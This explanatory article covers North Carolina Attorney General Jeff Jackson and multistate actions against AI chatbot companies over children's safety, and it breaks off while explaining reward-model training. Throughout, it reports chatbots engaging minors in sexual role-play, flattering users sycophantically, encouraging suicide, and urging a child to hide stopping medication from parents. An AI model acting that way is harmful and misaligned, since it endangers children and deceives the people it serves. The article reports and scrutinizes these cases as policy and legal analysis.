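# Jeff Jackson's statements on AI chatbots and children's safety

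## Jackson's office and the chatbot reports of 2025

Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, has been attorney general of North Carolina since January 1, 2025. A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can investigate companies and sue them under the state's consumer protection law. In August 2025 Jackson co-led a letter in which 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about chatbots that hold sexualized or otherwise harmful conversations with children, and he has returned to the subject repeatedly since. Some of the statements under his name are his own, and much of the rest is joint text that he signed with dozens of others.

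Jackson was born in 1982 and worked as a prosecutor in Gaston County, west of Charlotte, before he went into politics. Local Democrats picked him in 2014 to fill a vacant seat in the state senate, where he served until he entered the US House of Representatives in January 2023. There he became widely known for videos, many on TikTok, that explained how Congress works. After the Republican legislature redrew his district, he ran for attorney general instead and beat the Republican Dan Bishop in November 2024 by 51% to 49%.

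### What the office can do to a technology company

Jackson's main legal tool is Section 75-1.1 of North Carolina's General Statutes, which dates from 1969 and bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The section does not mention software or children, but it covers almost every business activity. Other sections of the same chapter, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Monopolies, Trusts and Consumer Protection*, let the attorney general question a company's officers and employees under oath and demand its books and papers. If they refuse, he can seek a court order, and anyone who disobeys it is in contempt of court. He can also sue for an injunction, and a judge who finds a violation may order the company to return money it gained from the violation.

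Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Civil penalty*, a judge may impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, but only if the company knowingly violated a statute or did something that a court order had specifically prohibited. The judge must also weigh the harm, how long it lasted, the company's wealth and anything it did to put things right. A single $5,000 penalty is negligible for a company the size of Meta or Google, so the total depends on how violations are counted. Each further week of a continuing violation is a separate offense under the chapter, and the total would rise quickly if every affected child were also a separate violation. Nobody knows yet how a court would count a chatbot's replies.

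Ordinary crimes are mostly out of Jackson's hands. Local district attorneys prosecute them, and he generally steps in only when one of them asks.

He can also join other states in an investigation, a lawsuit or a multistate letter. Such a letter warns a company or makes a request, but has no legal force of its own. It does put the company on notice, which may help a state that later has to show the company knew what it was doing.

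### The suits against TikTok and Meta

When Jackson took over from Josh Stein, now the governor, the office was already suing two social media companies over harm to children. Stein had joined a multistate suit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023, and had sued TikTok and its parent company ByteDance in October 2024. Both suits are about how the companies designed their products more than about any particular post or video. That makes them the obvious template for a case about chatbots, where no third party writes the harmful message.

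The state makes a single claim against TikTok under section 75-1.1. It alleges that ByteDance acted unfairly by designing the app to be addictive to minors although it knew that compulsive use harms them, and deceptively by assuring the public that the app was safe for young users. A judge in the state's Business Court let the case go ahead in August 2025. He likened the app's alleged addictiveness to that of roulette, according to Carolina Journal's *Business judge will not throw out NC suit against TikTok*.

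TikTok appealed. Carolina Journal's *TikTok urges top NC court to dismiss Jackson's lawsuit* reports that TikTok's lawyers say the attorney general wants to use state consumer law to punish seven out-of-state entities. ABC11's *North Carolina Supreme Court hears arguments in TikTok lawsuit* (2026) covered the state Supreme Court hearing on September 9, 2026, where the dispute was about jurisdiction and hardly about harm. News From The States reported that TikTok's attorney argued the company had neither designed the contested features in North Carolina nor tailored them to users there. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The jurisdiction question also matters for chatbot companies, since most are based outside the state and offer the same product nationwide.

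The Meta case went to federal trial in California in August 2026. On August 26, the company settled with 47 state attorneys general, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing, as Tech Policy Press editor Dean Jackson (2026) noted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) put the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, subject to the court's approval. North Carolina's share is between $451 million and $645 million, depending on whether YouTube and TikTok reach similar settlements, according to Bomey and Moore (2026) in *Social media is having its Big Tobacco moment*.

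Jackson himself called the money "secondary". In his newsletter, Jackson (2026), in *Inside the landmark Meta deal*, wrote that the states expected to win a huge sum at trial but not the thing they most wanted, which was a set of protections built into the apps. Judges, he argued, find it hard to write detailed rules for software and easy to impose a fine. So the states bargained over default settings for users under 18:

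- a limit of two hours a day, and no feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
- hidden like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- an independent auditor with access to Meta's internal information

Only a parent can loosen the defaults. At the press conference, Jackson gave a second reason. Bomey and Moore quoted him as saying that years of further litigation "would risk losing another generation".

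In his newsletter, Jeff Jackson writes from the winning side, describing the whole investigation as something "we" did, though Stein's office had begun the case. He quotes the most damaging lines from Meta's internal documents without including the company's response. Some observers also objected to the deal. As Dean Jackson summarized it, they worried that the states had won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a legislature or a court had imposed them. Supporters of the deal would see that as a reason to settle. Companies could raise similar free speech objections over chatbots.

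The lawsuits could have inspired the first chatbot letter, but the settlement came a year after it. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Continues Efforts to Protect Children from Deepfake Pornography* (2025), the press release that announced the letter, also reported that a judge had just unsealed video in the TikTok case. According to the department, the video showed TikTok employees acknowledging that the company had designed the app to addict minors at the expense of their health.

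### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company has built or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Examples include Replika and Character.AI, where people talk to characters that other users have created and which is probably the best known among teenagers. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, is meant for many uses, such as homework and recipes. The two categories overlap. A lonely teenager can treat ChatGPT as a confidant, and Meta put role-playing personas inside the same assistant that answers ordinary questions on Instagram and WhatsApp.

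Both kinds run on the same technology. A language model produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far, together with instructions that the company or the character's creator has written and the user usually does not see. In a short exchange, those instructions strongly influence the replies. After several hundred messages, the user's words and the model's own earlier replies make up most of the text the model is continuing, so a story that has turned into a romance tends to continue as one. Training can also encourage this. Companies tune their models partly on which replies people prefer, and people like agreement, so the models tend to produce sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user to win approval at the expense of truth or safety.

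This is dangerous when a user talks about suicide. A model that goes along with the mood of the conversation may echo despair where a friend would interrupt it, and a model playing a devoted lover has to break character to suggest calling a parent. In August 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. It wrote that a chatbot may point to a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

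The number of teenagers who use chatbots in this way is less clear than the most quoted figure suggests. That figure comes from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for children's safety online. For its 2025 report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, researchers at NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May of that year. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one regularly (a few times a month or more).

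The questionnaire defined companions broadly, as digital friends or characters that one can text or talk with at any time. It counted ChatGPT and similar tools when teenagers used them as companions, but not when they used them only for homework help. The 72% figure therefore includes teenagers who tried a role-play once out of curiosity, and it is not the share who use Character.AI or Replika. About a third had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, from conversation practice to romance, and this figure is more useful for assessing the worry about emotional attachment.

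### What was public by August 2025

On April 26, 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal on test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of which used celebrities' voices. Testers posed as minors in some conversations and as adults in others. In one exchange, a persona with the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena engaged in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who had identified as a 14-year-old girl. In others, personas posing as children took part in sexual role-play with adults. Horwitz also reported that Meta had loosened its limits to allow romantic role-play, despite warnings from its staff. Meta called the testing manufactured and unrepresentative of how people use its products, but also added restrictions.

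A month later the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), Alan Wilson, sent Meta a letter signed by 28 attorney general's offices. Jackson did not sign it, which may be entirely because all 28 offices were held by Republicans. The August letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), stated that "many of us" had written to Meta in May, but Jackson was not among them.

Wilson and the other signatories put six questions to Meta, to be answered by June 10. They asked whether the company had removed guardrails to permit sexual or romantic role-play, whether such role-play was still available to users under 18 or involved personas presented as minors, and whether Meta meant to stop it. The letter adds little evidence, because nearly every fact in it about the chatbots comes from the one Journal article. The signatories also draw a conclusion that the article's material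 does not support. When a tester asked the Cena persona what would happen if a police officer walked in, the chatbot described an arrest for statutory rape, and the signatories take this as proof that the tool was aware of its wrongdoing. A language model can write a plausible arrest scene without any such awareness. The more damaging fact is that text about the crime did not stop the role-play.

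Tests like these are open to the objection that the testers set out to get bad responses. Horwitz's next report, published by Reuters on August 14, was less open to that objection because it relied on Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say. The rules permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and their examples of acceptable replies included a compliment on an eight-year-old's body. They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them, and that its enforcement had been uneven. The document does not show how often a chatbot held such a conversation with a real child.

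Four days after the Reuters report, Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making chatbots. Jackson had no part in that investigation either. According to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*, Paxton was concerned about privacy and about chatbots that posed as a source of mental health care.

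The most serious claims were allegations that families made in private lawsuits, not court findings. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February. ITC.ua's *Protect children or be held accountable* reports that he had grown attached to a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexual and emotional relationship and encouraged his suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Google denied any role in designing or running the app.

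Families in Texas brought the second prominent suit in December 2024. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* summarizes one of their allegations as a Character.AI chatbot telling a teenager it was okay to kill his parents after they limited his screen time. The chatbot's message in the complaint is somewhat less direct, expressing understanding for children who kill their parents after years of abuse.

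In May 2025 the judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no judge or jury in those cases ruled on whether a chatbot had caused a child's death.

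## The August 2025 letter to AI companies

On August 25, 2025, eleven days after the Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules, 44 attorneys general sent a letter to the heads of AI companies. Jackson led it with Kwame Raoul of Illinois, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee. The signatories came from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Ken Paxton of Texas, who had opened his own investigation a week earlier, did not sign.

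The letter is addressed to Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. These thirteen names cover twelve companies, because Luka makes Replika. Some sell AI companions and others sell general-purpose chatbots. The attorneys general gave them all the same warning, but described alleged misconduct only at Meta, Google and Character.AI.

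The National Association of Attorneys General lists Jackson among the four leaders of the coalition behind the letter. Two other sources misstate his part. WSOC-TV's *Attorney General takes action to protect children online* says he acted "along with 44 other attorneys general", but the total of 44 includes him. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI* names Josh Stein as North Carolina's co-leader, though Stein had left the office to become governor that January. The same press release says Louisiana's Liz Murrill led the coalition, when she had only signed the letter. It is not clear which of the four leaders wrote the text, so the wording is better evidence of what Jackson would sign than of how he would express himself.

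### From Meta's rules to a warning

The attorneys general began with Meta's rules, which "uniformly revolted" them, and wrote that such conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws. They then argued that the danger went beyond Meta, citing one lawsuit "against Google" over a teenager's suicide and another against Character.AI. The first is apparently Megan Garcia's, in which Google was a co-defendant and the chatbot was Character.AI's, so both examples involve the same product. They also mentioned "broader structural and systemic harms" but cited nothing to support this.

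The attorneys general next argued that the companies should act because they have immediate access to data about their users' conversations, which makes each company "the most immediate line of defense". This is a fair point, since parents rarely see a child's chats and a company can scan them automatically. But close monitoring reduces users' privacy, which attorneys general also care about. In October 2026, Raoul and many other attorneys general objected to Character.AI's store of intimate conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

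The signatories added that companies benefit from children's use of their products and so have "a legal obligation to them as consumers". This is probably the letter's strongest legal argument. Consumer protection laws such as North Carolina's Section 75-1.1 do not exclude young customers, and a state that sues in its own name does not have to show that a child paid for anything. At least eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

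The attorneys general then drew a comparison with social media, which they said had harmed children partly because government watchdogs "did not do their job fast enough", an unusual admission from watchdogs. In August 2025 the states were still trying to prove that harm in court, and Meta later settled without conceding it. The point about speed is better supported, since the states' suit against Meta took almost three years to settle. Even then, none of the new protections Meta (2026) listed dealt specifically with AI characters.

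The comparison with social media is also imperfect. A chatbot company's responsibility is easier to argue, since no other user writes the harmful message. But the states had years of research and internal documents on social media, while in August 2025 they had little evidence of how many children chatbots had hurt.

The letter ends with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Unlike the May letter to Meta, it contains no questions or deadline. The National Association of Attorneys General described it as a notification that proposed no specific enforcement actions.

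### Can a chatbot's output be a crime?

The letter's central principle is that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". This leaves open who has committed the offense, and the attorneys general did not name a criminal statute. Laws against sexual approaches to children generally depend on what the accused knew and intended. North Carolina's law on soliciting a child by computer, for instance, requires an intent to commit an unlawful sex act and an effort to bring about a meeting. A language model cannot meet anyone, and courts have no settled way to decide whether one has intent.

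A prosecutor would therefore have to look for intent among the company's staff, and Meta's rules provide less evidence of it than they first appear to. Meta had approved romantic talk with children, which is repellent but may well not be a crime. Sexual role-play more plausibly would be one, but Meta had forbidden it. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a line that made it "unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying".

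Skrmetti offered the best reply on the day the letter went out. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), he distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which "can be fixed", from people who adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". On this view, the people who approved the rules had the intent. That points to the right defendants, but the state would still need a statute that covers what they approved.

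In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also considered which person was behind an AI agent's actions, in a case about hacking. According to Techdirt's explanation of the ruling, a person rather than the AI agent "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law, but it is hard to decide which person. The case is only an analogy because that law is very different from those on child exploitation.

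Florida's James Uthmeier, who signed the letter, has gone furthest in testing its claim about crime. He expanded an investigation of OpenAI to look at possible criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he proposed legislation that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such cases.

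Most civil claims avoid the problem because they do not depend on criminal intent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes families' suits as applying familiar doctrines, such as negligence and strict liability for defective products. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, argue that the chatbot was a defective product. That claim does not require them to show that ChatGPT or anyone at OpenAI intended his death.

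### Free speech and Section 230

The attorneys general did not mention the First Amendment, which is probably the companies' most important defense. Character.AI raised it in Garcia's case, comparing her claims with failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. Judge Anne Conway was unconvinced, finding that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

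This was only an early ruling, and Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. The case settled before she had to decide more. The argument has since come up in another federal case in Florida, where a widow claims that ChatGPT helped plan the university shooting that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

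Since *Ginsberg v. New York* in 1968, the Supreme Court has let states keep sexual material from minors even if adults may lawfully see it. That gives states a good legal basis for restricting the worst conversations, such as explicit role-play, but it would help less with a chatbot that flirts or professes love. For those cases, a state might do better to challenge how the company designed or advertised the product. A company that assures parents its chatbot is safe while knowing otherwise is deceiving them in its own advertising.

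The other likely defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for material that others post. It applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own model writes the replies. A company could respond that users create the characters on Character.AI and that any reply depends partly on what the user typed.

Later decisions are somewhat encouraging for the states, though most come from related areas of law. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims over TikTok's addictive features, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In July, a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over its AI's false statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist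 Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks plaintiffs are reframing their claims to depend less on treating the company as the publisher of someone else's words, and does not see a general retreat from Section 230.

### Does "Don't hurt kids" tell an engineer what to build?

The attorneys general called "Don't hurt kids" an "easy bright line that lets you know exactly how to proceed", but an engineer can't work out from that rule alone how a chatbot should respond when a 15-year-old asks for help with a love story, asks a frank question about sex, or writes that she wants to die. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any of these would avoid some harms and cause others. The engineer also has to decide how certain the system must be that a user is a minor, and what failure rate is acceptable, since no language model follows its instructions every time.

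The signatories also told the companies to "err on the side of child safety, always". This suggests treating users of uncertain age as children, in which case some adults would get a restricted product or have to prove their age. The letter does not discuss age assurance (estimating or verifying whether a user is a minor), even though most special protections for children depend on it.

In the letter's defense, Meta's failure had little to do with engineering. Someone had written down a compliment on an eight-year-old's body as an acceptable reply, and "Don't hurt kids" is an adequate rule against that. The 44 offices, which work under different laws, could object without agreeing on a technical standard. For harder cases, the slogan gives only a general direction.

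### What would show that a company "knowingly" harmed children?

"Knowingly" could mean that a company knows a particular user is a child, that its chatbot sometimes has sexual conversations with children, or that such conversations harm them. A company could admit knowing that failures occur in general but deny knowing about the child in the case. In a similar argument about the Florida shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

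A record of safety work can also help a company. Quinn Emanuel describes a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won partly because its extensive efforts to reduce false output weighed against a finding of negligence. But safety testing also produces documents that show which failures a company found. This could give companies a reason not to look for failures, although courts often treat a company that deliberately avoids learning about a problem as if it knew.

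The states' best evidence is likely to come from internal records, such as Meta's written rules and the unsealed video of TikTok employees. In October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that Character.AI had marketed itself as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The court has not tested this allegation. The August letter put the companies that received it on notice, but its warning was too general to prove that a company knew of a particular defect.

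In North Carolina the word matters mainly for civil penalties, since Jackson could seek an injunction without proving knowledge.

### Jackson's statement of August 26

Jackson commented in his own name the next day in the North Carolina Department of Justice's press release. He said that AI "can create enormous opportunities" but that companies "must do far more" to keep users safe, especially children. "There's no excuse for putting kids' physical or mental health in jeopardy," he added. "These platforms need to step up now."

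Jackson's statement is milder and broader than the letter. He did not accuse anyone of a crime or threaten to sue, and his concern extended to adult users. One reason for the difference is that he was also commenting on a second action, in which 47 attorneys general had asked search engines and payment companies to act against deepfake pornography. His co-leaders used sharper language. Skrmetti said that innovation that hurts children is "a plague", and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) quotes Raoul as saying that "children are not guinea pigs".

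Jackson's department was more precise than the joint letter on two points. It quoted Meta's document directly on "romantic or sensual" conversations, while the letter used a phrase that closely follows Reuters' summary. It also said the attorneys general were urging companies to review and revise their policies, a reasonable request that the letter never makes explicitly.

The press release closes with advice to parents:

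- Review privacy settings and set up parental controls, while recognizing that these tools are limited and often hard to use. The department wrote that "there is no substitute" for limiting screen time.
- Talk to children about deepfake pornography and how people use it for extortion.
- Remind them to be careful about what they share with "a friend, a stranger, or an AI tool".
- Watch for changes in their behavior.
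- Report deepfake pornography of a minor to the police, the FBI and the CyberTipline, a national reporting service.

Only the third item mentions AI tools directly, and it is about privacy. The list does not suggest asking children which chatbots they use, or whether one has become a friend or romantic partner. That would have been the most relevant advice for parents who had just read about Meta.

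### What the companies changed

On August 29, 2025, four days after the letter, Meta announced new safeguards. It had already removed the offending passages from its rules, and it said it was now training its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm and suicide with them, and temporarily limiting which AI characters minors could use. *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report* (Singh, 2025) links the new safeguards to the Reuters investigation. It also mentions an inquiry by Senator Josh Hawley, but does not mention the attorneys general.

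In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced controls that would let parents block particular AI characters, turn off private chats with all of them, and see what topics their teenagers discussed. Mosseri runs Instagram and Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its existing AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software flagged as likely teenagers, though Meta's general assistant stayed available. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that the announcement came days before a trial against Meta in New Mexico.

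Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) reported that about 10% of the app's 20 million users were under 18. The company said it was responding partly to news reports and to "questions from regulators". None of the three companies came closer to crediting the attorneys general, but Character.AI did not name the regulators, and the August letter had asked no questions. Several states were already investigating Character.AI, and families were suing it.

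The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was introducing a new age-assurance system. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates welcomed the ban, while others questioned how the age checks would work. A year later, the attorneys general in the bankruptcy case complained that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

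OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections within ChatGPT that switches on when users give their age as 13 to 17 or when software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Engineers can test specific rules like these more easily than a general instruction such as "Don't hurt kids".

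Common Sense Media did test them. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had run a set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, and repeated them after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated October 7, 2026, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT did reliably refuse explicit sexual role-play, the problem closest to the one that prompted the August letter. Other protections did worse:

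- After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health tests that called for it.
- It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe kinds of harm.
- It still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person.
- Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of such conversations.

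OpenAI disputed the results. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's claim that most of the testing may have taken place before "activation of parental controls was complete". This might explain why the new accounts sent no alerts while older ones did. The institute's explanation, that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages, would also account for this difference. OpenAI's objection explains much less about the missed crisis referrals, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line whether or not a parent has linked an account.

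Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, and it also campaigns for stricter protection of children, so it has interests on both sides. Its testers were playing teenagers, so the failure rates may differ in real use. Still, when testers using accounts registered to adults told ChatGPT that they were 13, the chatbot acknowledged their age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days of repeated testing. That result is hard to explain by unfinished parental controls.

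## Later letters on delusions, self-harm and sexual images

Three months after the August letter, Jackson again led a coalition, this time to stop Congress from taking away some of the powers his warning relied on. Other attorneys general then sent AI companies the most detailed demands of the period, but Jackson did not sign them. In January 2026, he led another letter, about sexual images made with the chatbot Grok.

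### The letter to Congress, November 25, 2025

In November 2025, House Republicans were reportedly considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The ban would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban.

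Jackson led the letter with Letitia James of New York, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists the same four lead states and counts 36 signatories, including North Carolina.

The attorneys general argued that AI was already hurting people and Congress had passed no comprehensive protections, so a ban on state AI laws would remove existing rules without replacing them. They also argued that states can respond to a new technology faster than Congress can. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* summarizes their legal argument that states need "narrowly tailored" new laws, such as those on deepfakes, alongside their older consumer protection laws.

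The signatories gave chatbots as one of several examples, along with voice-cloning scams and election misinformation. Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban on State AI Protections* quotes the passage on chatbots at length. The signatories were "deeply troubled by sycophantic and delusional generative AI outputs", which they linked to mental illness, suicide and violence. They also wrote that chatbots were engaging children in graphic sexual role-play, encouraging suicide, promoting eating disorders and suggesting that children put the AI ahead of friends and family.

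In the North Carolina Department of Justice's press release *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025), Jackson objected that Congress had passed no real safeguards of its own and might now stop the states from acting. He said that taking away the states' authority would "make it easier for criminals and scammers to hurt people". His statement did not mention children or chatbots, though his department did elsewhere in the release.

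The coalition's argument about a gap in the law is strong, but it applies only loosely to North Carolina's chatbot problem. The state laws the department cited cover AI in child pornography, revenge porn and sextortion, not chatbot conversations. Jackson's main tool against a chatbot company is Section 75-1.1, which is not an AI law. It might have survived a ban limited to laws written specifically for AI, but it might not have survived a broader one.

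The companies' best argument is that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow and would hold them back against foreign rivals. President Trump made a similar case when he called for "one Federal Standard". A company can't easily run a different chatbot in each state, so the strictest state's rules may end up applying everywhere. But that is a stronger reason for Congress to write national rules, which the attorneys general said they would help with, than for blocking state rules before national ones exist.

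Congress left the ban out of the defense bill, and Trump turned to an executive order that December. The letter's influence is hard to judge because more than 270 state lawmakers also objected. Jackson's department had already said that attorneys general "successfully defeated" the summer proposal, which gives them too much credit. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) also mentions state lawmakers' opposition.

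### The December letter, which Jackson did not sign

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same AI companies that had received the August letter. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, JB McCuskey of West Virginia and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts led the effort. Neither the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) nor the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists North Carolina among the signatories. North Carolina is also absent from the letter itself, where the signatures go from New York straight to North Dakota.

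Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, another leader of the August letter, also did not sign. The other two leaders and Brown of Utah signed. The letter's demands cannot be attributed to Jackson, though his absence does not show that he disagreed with them.

The 42 attorneys general (2025) defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Their examples include flattery, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The list closely follows OpenAI's May 2025 account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong.

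Their definition of a delusional output is much broader. It covers anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", including replies in which a chatbot presents itself as human, whether or not the user holds a delusion. Read literally, it would include a wrong date in a history answer. Some of the demands apply only to "dangerous" or "potentially harmful" outputs, but others have no such limit.

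The signatories linked chatbots to six deaths:

- a 76-year-old New Jersey man, whom a flirtatious Meta chatbot had invited to New York
- a 35-year-old Florida man, whom police killed
- a 56-year-old Connecticut man and his 83-year-old mother, in a murder-suicide
- a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, who killed themselves

The last two are apparently Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The signatories also cited hospitalizations for psychosis and a poisoning. Most of this evidence comes from news reports, and the letter says only that the reports "implicated" chatbots. Four of the six dead were adults, so protecting children better would not have been enough.

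The section on children gives graphic examples. In one, a chatbot playing a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. The attorneys general described the examples as conversations that parents had publicly reported, but most come from one report by ParentsTogether Action, a campaign group whose adult researchers posed as children on Character.AI. The examples show what the product could do, but not how often it did so with real children.

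The signatories also carelessly wrote that 72% of teenagers had reported "an interaction with an AI chatbot". The figure matches Common Sense Media's result for the use of AI companions, which is a narrower category.

### What the 42 offices demanded

The August letter had contained no specific demands. This one had sixteen, and the attorneys general asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. The main ones were:

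- **Safety tests:** Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before releasing them.
- **Recalls:** Withdraw a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs.
- **Warnings:** Keep a clear warning permanently visible on the screen where users type.
- **Outside audits:** Let independent auditors examine models, with their work open to state and federal regulators. Let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish without the company's approval.

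The companies would also have to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, notify users exposed to harmful outputs, and adapt conversations to users' ages.

Testing and outside audits are the most useful of these, because they produce evidence that people outside the company can check. A recall is simple when the chatbot runs on the company's own servers, but a company can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. A permanent warning is easy to add, but it may do little for someone who already believes the chatbot is alive.

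The legal argument is more specific than in August. The signatories cited statutes against encouraging crimes, corrupting minors and giving mental health advice without a license. They also cited *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which Massachusetts' highest court upheld the conviction of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself. The case supports the idea that words alone can be criminal, but it doesn't help with intent because Carter was a person, not a chatbot.

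ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and said it "shares their concerns". Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. It is unclear whether any company accepted the sixteen demands by the deadline, and companies could have replied to the attorneys general privately.

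### How training on approval produces flattery

The attorneys general blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more replies that the reward model scores highly.

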